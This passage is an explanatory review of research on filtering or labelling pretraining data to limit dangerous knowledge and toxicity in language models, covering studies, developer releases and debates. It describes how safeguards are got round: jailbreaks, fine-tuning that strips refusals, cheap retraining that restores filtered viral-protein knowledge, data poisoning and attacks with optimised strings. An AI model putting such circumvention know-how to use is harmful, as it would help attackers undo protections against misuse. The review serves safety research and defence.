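| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering harmed the model's performance on medicine roughly twice as much as document filtering did, as Rathi and Radford would predict, but it also did roughly twice as much harm on biology. With either method, the loss on medicine rose three to four times as much as the loss on biology. By this measure, token filtering was stronger but no more selective. The comparison covers only one document threshold, so token filtering might still do less harm on biology at equal medical loss. However, a stricter document filter would have had trouble matching the token filter's effect on medicine, since the one tested already removed 99% of medical documents.

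The two studies also differ on how much harder token filtering is to undo than document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much medical fine-tuning to undo token filtering, while Rathi and Radford's figures for their largest model imply a factor of almost nine. Differences in model size, optimiser and threshold could each contribute to the gap.

The scaling trend has better support. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with and without specialised data. As size increased, the gap between the two sets of models kept widening on the removed subjects but stayed small on other text. Their main dual-use experiments covered virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to the concern than general medicine. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found the same trend in models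 of protein sequences.

### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models. Such models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool adds to the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

*Beyond Data Filtering* makes a similar argument from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If ordinary dangerous text works the same way, a classifier that misses a fixed share of it will eventually let through enough to affect the model, because the number of missed documents grows with the dataset. But most text about toxins or viruses isn't designed to influence a model, as planted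 documents are, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats the question as open.

The experiments so far cannot settle whether the trend would reverse in much larger models. The largest model tested has 5 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 600 times larger. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful if the trend did reverse, because a model without the background knowledge would have to reason through a dangerous task at length. A monitor reading that reasoning would then have more chances to catch it.

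## Whether missing knowledge prevents misuse

A filtered model can score close to chance on an exam about toxins and still help someone misuse them. The exam measures what the model knows. Misuse also depends on what the model can work out or look up, and on whether anyone can train the missing knowledge back in.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that screen prompts and answers, but dangerous knowledge stays in the model's parameters. A user may get it out with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past these safeguards, and a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the classifiers. Filtering could address both problems, because neither the user nor the thief would gain much from a model that never learned the subject.

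Critics object that removing text about weapons also removes science that doctors and researchers need. They also argue that a capable model might infer the missing facts from the remaining training data, that a model with a search tool can look them up, and that anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model on the removed text.

### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company does not rely on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that jailbreaks and theft would not be a worry if a model lacked the knowledge. But when Anthropic filtered out only information directly about such weapons, it had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities in these fields.

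Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that a filter strong enough to work would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. This would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the lower risk would be worth it. Wei also expected filtering to lose value as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic tried to filter for this too, but did not get enough assurance against misuse.

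Anthropic instead prefers Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. A developer can update a classifier when someone finds a new jailbreak, but changing a pretraining filter requires retraining the model. Wei limited his argument to subjects with many legitimate uses and did not rule out filtering data on other subjects.

This is compatible with the more positive results that Chen and colleagues had published from the same company, though some readers found the two hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues' filter left the model with two thirds of its advantage over guessing on WMDP, which is a good result for an experiment on whether filtering works at all, but a poor basis for declaring a model safe. According to one commenter, Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, its leading model of May 2025, hoping to keep the model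 below the level of risk at which its policy requires stronger protections, but could not show conclusively that it had succeeded. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Wei's.

### What Kyle O'Brien wanted to know

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's statement but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Wei had given no numbers, and O'Brien asked how much harmless knowledge the model had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and what had replaced the removed documents. In his own experiments, replacing them with extra general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

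He also had questions about the tests. Multiple-choice questions and realistic tasks designed by experts could produce different results, and Wei had not said which kind Anthropic used, or whether Anthropic had run the experiments at all rather than extrapolating from simpler ones.

Filtering with a crude blocklist and replacing the removed documents with random web pages might produce the small effects and large drawbacks that Wei described, even if a better filter would not. But O'Brien's evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters and mostly from multiple-choice tests, while Wei was writing about frontier models, which can combine facts into plans and find missing facts themselves. Neither side has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered frontier models on realistic tasks, which would settle the matter.

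O'Brien also thought that developers could avoid much of the harm to science. Few people need advanced virology, so a developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and give it to more than 99% of users. Registered biologists would get a copy trained further on the removed text. The developer would then have to check who qualifies, and a researcher without an institution might find it hard to register.

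### Closed models and open-weight models

O'Brien's strongest point is about open-weight models. Users run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't screen conversations, and they can undo refusal training with a little fine-tuning. The developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $b$ be the share of misuse attempts that get past all the other safeguards, and $k$ the share of those in which the model knows enough to help. The share of attempts that succeed is $bk$. A filter that lowers $k$ to $k'$ therefore prevents a share

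$$b\,(k-k')$$

of all attempts. Suppose that a filter lowers $k$ from 0.8 to 0.4, and that a closed model's classifiers stop 99 attempts in 100. These numbers are invented.

| Model | $b$ | Successes in 10,000 attempts, unfiltered | Filtered | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with classifiers | 0.01 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Open-weight | 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The filter prevents a hundred times as much misuse in the open-weight model as in the closed one, while honest scientists lose the same knowledge in both. Anthropic can therefore reasonably reject a filter that an open-weight developer ought to use. Wei and O'Brien may also disagree less than they seem to. A closed model moves to the second row if someone steals its parameters, so a filter's value to a closed developer depends partly on how well the developer protects them.

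The formula assumes that $b$ and $k$ are independent, and they probably aren't. A person skilled enough to defeat the classifiers can probably supply some of the missing knowledge too, so the filter would prevent fewer than 40 of the successes in the first row. A bigger problem is that the second row assumes nobody looks up the missing facts or retrains the model.

### Working it out or looking it up

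Several commenters on O'Brien's work argued that a sufficiently intelligent model could reinvent today's weapons from general science, as people first did. It might do so without being told that it was designing a weapon, since a user could describe only the desired effect. If they are right, a developer could prevent this only by removing the science itself or the model's ability to reason.

The objection that a model could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning is hard to test on the small models in the published experiments, which reason poorly with or without a filter. It will matter more as models improve. But a model that has to derive each step has more chances to make a mistake than one that remembers the answer, and some practical details can only be learned through laboratory work. Rathi and Radford's point that long reasoning gives a monitor more to catch applies only to closed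 models, because nobody monitors an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

The evidence is worse for filtering when a model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, and that none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that combined this with further training. One commenter on Wei's statement argued that to stop a model with a search tool from misusing what it finds, a developer needs either to train the model not to do so or to have a monitor that catches it, and that filtering adds nothing once either is in place.

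That argument works only if the other safeguard is nearly perfect. In the first row of the table, the classifiers stop 99% of attempts, and the filter still stops half of the rest. The argument fails for open-weight models because users can remove both of the other safeguards. However, users can still get around the filter by looking up the missing information.

In 2025, O'Brien argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because a person who can give it that tool can also search. By autumn 2026 he had changed his mind. AI agents help him enormously with his experiments even though he knows how to program, so being able to do something without a model doesn't mean the model is no help. He wrote that his paper may have been too optimistic, that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that he worried about companies treating it as a robust solution. He still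 thinks developers should filter, but he also wants them to invest urgently in safeguards that survive retraining.

### The price of undoing a filter

The best-measured objection is that someone could retrain a model to restore the missing knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much retraining this takes for protein language models. These models treat a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids, and they learn by filling in letters that the researchers have hidden. Biologists use them to predict what a protein will do and to design new ones. Someone could also use them to design a more dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the parameters, which lets others retrain the models.

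Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained one version of each size on the full dataset and others with viral proteins left out. They defined six tiers of exclusion, each a subset of the one above it.

| Tier | Proteins it excludes |
|---|---|
| 0 | those of all viruses, and close relatives found in other organisms |
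| 1 | those of all viruses |
| 2 | those of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) |
| 3 | those of viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | those of viral pathogens of concern |
| 5 | those of influenza A |

They trained filtered models only for tiers 0 to 3, and at 3 billion parameters only for tiers 0 and 1. They used the two narrowest tiers to sort the test proteins.

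Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and by more in larger models. The loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008. A second test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect correlated with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered (tier 1) model. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. The filtered model got about a third of the usual benefit of scale on viral proteins, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%, and nearly all of it on other proteins.

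These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Among the families with enough test proteins, retroviruses, which include HIV, account for about 78% of the rise in the largest tier 1 model's loss. They are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the mutation predictions got worse. Predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. A developer worried about a particular virus would have to test that virus, because a good average could come entirely from another family. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

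At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 and raised the viral loss 1.6 times as much, yet surprisingly had almost no effect on the model's performance on other proteins. Wei found that broad filters on chemistry and biology text did harm the model's other knowledge. The difference may be that a model can learn about other proteins with few viral ones in its training data, while a textbook chapter on infection also teaches cell biology.

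Leaving some virus families out of the training data had little effect on the others, so the models did not reconstruct a missing family from its neighbours. This is some evidence against the worry that a model will rediscover what was filtered out, but a protein model predicts missing parts of a sequence and cannot reason to a conclusion as a large language model can.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered models' loss. The table gives the compute for tier 0 in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations). The dollar figures use Maiwald and colleagues' rate of 4 dollars an hour for an H100 processor.

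| Parameters | Compute to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The largest model therefore lost its protection for less than 80 dollars, the most expensive recovery measured. This took less than half a percent of the compute used for pretraining. The price excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. That work is light for proteins because most of the data is public, but it could be much heavier for dangerous knowledge that exists only in scattered documents. Whoever retrains the model also needs to know how, though AI agents are making that skill less necessary.

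A safeguard that lasts much longer than the alternatives can still cost very little to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the further training in *Deep Ignorance*, which undid only part of the filter's effect, would cost about 50 dollars.

### Whether the price rises with size

The cost of recovery rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, undoing a filter in a 3-trillion-parameter model would cost about $80,000. That would deter most individuals but not a state or a well-funded group. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates a thousandfold from the data and ignores the difference between proteins and text.

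Part of the rise is trivial, because training a larger model on one token takes more compute. But Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models also needed more tokens. The larger models learned faster from each step of further training, but they had more to recover. Because all the models had the same pretraining budget, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew too, which contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford.

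The evidence that larger models need more tokens for recovery is good for only part of the range. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the compute for recovery rose at least ninefold while the model grew only about fourfold, so the number of tokens must have risen. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the number of tokens may not have risen. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so training it on the same number of tokens that restored the smaller one would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14 to 24.

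The two studies might also differ because of how they measure recovery. Developers usually pretrain larger models on more tokens, so if recovery takes a fixed number of tokens, that number is a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining budget. The absolute cost is more useful for judging a safeguard, because an attacker has to pay for all the compute that recovery takes.

### Storing the knowledge in removable parts

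Filtering gives a developer a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge no matter who uses it. Roland and colleagues tested removable modules that are meant to avoid this. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic in 2026.

GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge. On ordinary text, the model learns as usual. On text from category $c$, such as virology, it uses its general knowledge to make predictions, but training changes only the parameters $\theta_c$ of that category's module:

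$$\theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\ell(x),\qquad \theta_{\text{general}}\ \text{unchanged},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the text and $\eta$ is the step size. This is gradient routing, which means choosing which parameters each piece of text may change. Virology then accumulates in the virology module, and the developer can delete the module after training or leave it in for trusted users.

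Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* tests GRAM, a method that puts knowledge of each topic in a module that can be deleted. In the first experiment, which used children's stories sorted by topic, deleting a topic's module gave almost the same performance as training a separate model without that topic. The next experiment used web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering the training data did, without making the model worse in general. Deletion also resisted retraining on a small amount of the removed material about as well as filtering, while the same retraining easily reversed an unlearning method. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, up to 5 billion parameters.

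GRAM's advantage over filtering is therefore that it needs less compute, not that it is more effective. Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4=16$ versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering would take 16 runs. But a developer could instead filter once, as O'Brien suggests, and train copies further on the subjects each group of users needs. If restoring a subject takes less than a percent of the pretraining compute, as it did for proteins, all 16 versions would take little more compute than one. The ease of retraining that makes filters weak against attackers would then help the developer, and GRAM's saving would be much smaller than sixteenfold. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

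Roland and colleagues also found that GRAM works better when labels are missing. But the developer has to keep a complete copy of the model, and anyone who steals it gets every module. With filtering, no such copy exists unless the developer makes one. An open-weight developer would have to delete the modules before publishing, since users could turn on modules that were only switched off.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with their knowledge. Some dual-use abilities may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither method can separate them.

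### What developers have done

Developers of biological models have relied on filtering more than most developers. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which roughly corresponds to tier 2 in the protein experiments. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins, which made the model much worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but hardly any worse on other proteins. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can retrain them, and the results on how little retraining takes suggest that filtering may not prevent their misuse.

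OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its open-weight general language models of August 2025. Reflection did less filtering for its open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Reflection relies on post-training to protect against dangerous requests. In its own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. But anyone who downloads Beam can remove those refusals with further training. Reflection justifies the release mainly by arguing that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models.

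Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest published test of removing dangerous knowledge, though it isn't strictly a test of pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already pretrained. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company filtered the text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Rathi and Radford found late filtering much less effective, so one would expect a small effect here.

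Moonshot tested the model on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for K3.1 Pro trained on all the data and 81% for the released version. The extra training added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from training that Moonshot kept, such as general coding tasks. Removing the data did, however, double the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

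Maier calls the comparison rare and valuable, but notes that 81% is still high for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with models that are already available. It does not want its open models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and reports that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so on Moonshot's numbers the removal took K3.1 Pro from above an existing open model to below it. Even a small reduction can be enough when a release is judged against what is already available.

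The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as the closed model Anthropic had released in June, four months earlier, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and it finds that this gap has broadly held. If removing the security data delayed the spread of hacking skills, the delay was too short to show up in that estimate.

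## Filtering toxic text

Toxic text includes insults, threats, slurs and obscenity. Developers filtered it out of pretraining data years before they filtered dangerous knowledge, but the case for filtering it is weaker. A specialist fact about a toxin appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. But a model can compose an insult from ordinary words and familiar sentence patterns, which remain in the novels, court reports and news stories that a filter keeps. Models also need to recognise abuse in order to moderate comments or refuse to write a threatening letter, and they may learn this partly from reading abusive pages.

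O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. They suspect that filtering gives lasting protection only against knowledge. They offer this guess to reconcile their own results on biological threats with less encouraging results on toxicity.

### C4's list of bad words

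C4's rule against obscenities used a public word list originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed. The list includes "sex". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this rule and examined what the rule had removed.

The word-list filter removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. Any rule that rejects a page for a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages. If each word has a chance $q$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words is kept with probability $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 1 in 10,000, the rule removes 4% of 400-word pages and 33% of 4,000-word pages.

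Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

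Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Some of this gap may come from the dialect model, since a model trained on tweets could mistake any informal page with swearing for a minority dialect. But the gap is almost sevenfold for African American English. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were classified as African American English. They recommend against using word lists at all.

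Some later developers blocked whole websites instead. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) rejects pages based on their web addresses before processing any text, using a list of 4.6 million sites and a score for suspicious words in the address. Its developers found that common blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

### The cost of a toxicity classifier

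A classifier can take context into account, so it should make fewer of these mistakes. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and profanity. They filtered a version of C4 made without the word list, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset, and measured how often the models produced toxic text. They also fine-tuned the models to recognise toxic text and to answer questions. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on the unfiltered text.

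| Text removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a word on C4's list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | not reported |
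| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and made the model about 5% worse, on average, at recognising toxicity. This trade is less favourable than it looks, because Perspective API was used both to select the text to remove and to score the models' output. The loss was also larger on hateful statements that people had written to fool classifiers, where the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6 even though the model had been trained on labelled examples of the same kind.

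Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have become worse at answering questions because they had less text to learn from. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% of the text also left less to learn from, yet the model improved at both tasks (last row of the table).

They also found that using the quality classifier from Google's PaLM model to remove low-quality text from C4 raised toxic output by 7 to 11%. Books may help explain this, because they score high on quality and contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. But removing the highest-quality text instead also raised toxic output, by about 10%, so the quality score can't be the whole explanation.

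### Adding abuse on purpose

These tests measured toxic output before any post-training, but few people use a model in that state. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic pretraining text might make a model's toxicity easier to reduce afterwards. They trained models with the Olmo-1B design on C4 plus posts from 4chan, keeping the amount of C4 fixed and raising the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each step, and the datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

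Their argument is about how a model stores concepts. Suppose that each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

Steering can reduce toxicity by pushing the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. A push of size $\alpha$ also changes every other concept $j$ by $\alpha\,|v_{\text{toxic}}\cdot v_j|$, so a push of 10 units changes medical language by 8 units if its overlap with toxicity is 0.8, but by only 2 if the overlap is 0.2. In a small artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled with other concepts, and became less so as they appeared more often in the training data.

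In the real models, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity recognised toxic text about 0.9 percentage points more accurately when the model was trained with 25% 4chan data than when it was trained on C4 alone. The average gain is small, but steering uses only the 30 parts of the network where these classifiers are most accurate, and the number of parts with high accuracy grew.

The next table compares C4 alone with the 10% mixture, which responded best to steering. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that models tend to complete with toxic text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100. The loss, measured on ordinary web text, shows how much each treatment damages the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

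| Pretraining data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 | polite instructions | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 | medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | polite instructions | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
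| 10% 4chan | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model is more toxic than the C4 model without treatment, but usually less toxic with it. Comparing the two at the same steering strength exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering raises its loss more, so it is fairer to compare results with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering beats the C4 model with medium steering on ToxiGen, ties with it on the other test, and suffers less damage. With medium steering, the 4chan model clearly beats the strongly steered C4 model on ToxiGen but narrowly loses on the other test.

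The DPO rows are better evidence for developers, since many already use such training and the losses are nearly equal. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, showed much smaller benefits of 1.7 and 2.2 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with optimised strings of characters. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks on the 4chan model succeeded, compared with 46% on the C4 model. They used 200 prompts, so this difference could be due to chance.

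### Whether larger models need the examples

Li, Chen and colleagues tested only models of about a billion parameters, and their own theory gives a reason to expect a smaller benefit in larger ones. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two concepts is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{M}$ when there are far more concepts than dimensions. This minimum is about 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.008 for 16,384. Real overlaps can be much higher, but a wider model has more room to keep toxicity separate even if it is rare in the data.

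A large model is also trained on far more text. The best mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan, which would be about 0.03% of Olmo 3's training data. If a model needs a certain amount of abusive text to learn the concept, rather than a certain share, lightly filtered web text could easily supply it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the amount from that of the share, because the two rose together. Its baseline was also unusually clean, since C4 had already been filtered with the word list. The results are a good reason to doubt very strict toxicity filters, but they only weakly support adding 4chan to a frontier model's training data.

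### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. They used a language model to rewrite text scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. They turned text scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into educational articles on ethics.

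The last method inserted a special token, as a warning tag, at random places in harmful passages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and gave them all safety post-training, after which the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems then undid much of the safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after that fine-tuning.

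| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and the search procedure | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The tags and search procedure together brought the largest improvement, about 12 points, followed by rewriting (10.2) and refusals (8.5). The ethics articles contributed only 5.1 points, although Maini and colleagues credit them with the largest gain. The order of the steps could have affected these figures, since each step had less left to fix than the one before. Using the tags only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, so using them in pretraining mattered. The data changes up to the ethics articles had little effect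 on general ability, with averages over nine benchmarks between 42.7% and 43.5%.

Rewriting can introduce errors. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two victims hanging and a third on the ground. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about people "hanging from trees", though the original mentions no trees. The opening also omits the town and the year. Scoring has errors too. Llama 3.1 8B, which Maini and colleagues tried as a scorer but did not adopt, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses for supposedly suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure.

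O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average. It was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A model can pick up a way of answering from a few examples, so filtering similar examples out of pretraining offers little protection. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, worked on these models.

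The two groups disagree on whether filtering slightly helps or slightly hurts after fine-tuning, possibly because one fine-tuned on harmful examples and the other on mathematics. Filtering alone did not give much protection in either case.

### A safety verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, extend labelling with Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a label after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. The text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. The post-training examples contain the same labels. The finished model therefore labels its own writing as it generates it, without a special search procedure.

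They first compared the method with filtering and rewriting in an invented world of drugs and health effects. Users are allowed to ask what a drug does, even if the answer is heart failure, but not which drug causes heart failure. They trained a 135-million-parameter model with each method and attacked it both by starting its answer for it and by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

| Treatment of the data | Attacks that succeeded by starting the answer | After harmless fine-tuning |
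|---|---|---|
| Remove the forbidden statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove them and add safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the forbidden statements failed because the model could reverse a permitted fact: if drug B causes heart failure, then drug B is an answer to the forbidden question. Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all attacks but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%, while the model with verdicts reached 75%. This world was designed so that the harmful answers follow directly from harmless ones, so the results show that filtering can fail in this way, but not how often it does in real text.

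They then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model with verdicts complied with 7% of harmful requests. An ordinary model and the one from *Safety Pretraining* each complied with more than 75%, and the *Safety Pretraining* model still complied with more than 60% when it used its search procedure.

The comparison somewhat favours the model with verdicts, because Li, Tang and colleagues started only that model's answers with the marker that introduces a verdict. They also mixed about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the attacker's data. A company can do both if customers fine-tune and run the model through its service. When the researchers removed both measures, as would happen with an open-weight model, compliance rose from 7% to 79.5%. Even after harmless fine-tuning, removing them raised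 compliance from 0 to 20.75%.

With the verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, the model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, up from 80% with post-training verdicts alone, but its precision fell from 98% to 95%. Among models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those trained on verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size but still did worse than those trained on them in both stages. The improvement with size suggests that larger models need fewer examples to recognise harmful text, so labelling only the last part of their pretraining data may be enough.

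*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds written reflections to the text throughout pretraining, and one version of the method ends with a stage in which the model reads harmful documents with reflections attached. Only the reflections count towards the loss, so the model is trained to comment on abuse but not to produce it. Rathi and Radford used the same loss masking, and this method adds reflections for the model to learn to write. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final stage takes 14,585 training steps instead of about 5,000, because each sequence holds a single document and most of its tokens do not count towards the loss.

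### Remove, rewrite, label or keep

A developer who plans to post-train a model and run it as a service should probably keep most toxic text and label it. Labelling has the best results against attacks, and the model still trains on the kind of text it has to recognise. Labelling requires running a classifier over all the text, but so does filtering. The 0.6-billion-parameter classifier that Li, Tang and colleagues used adds about 12% to the compute for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model and less than 0.1% for a 300-billion-parameter model, by the usual estimates of two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. The main uncertainty is whether the results hold for larger models, since the largest they tested has 4 billion parameters.

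Removing toxic text makes more sense for a model that people will use without post-training, because it greatly reduces toxic output and no later step would do so. A classifier with a moderate threshold is a better choice than a word list. For any model, it is reasonable to block pornographic and fraudulent sites by address, as long as someone checks that the list doesn't include ordinary blogs.

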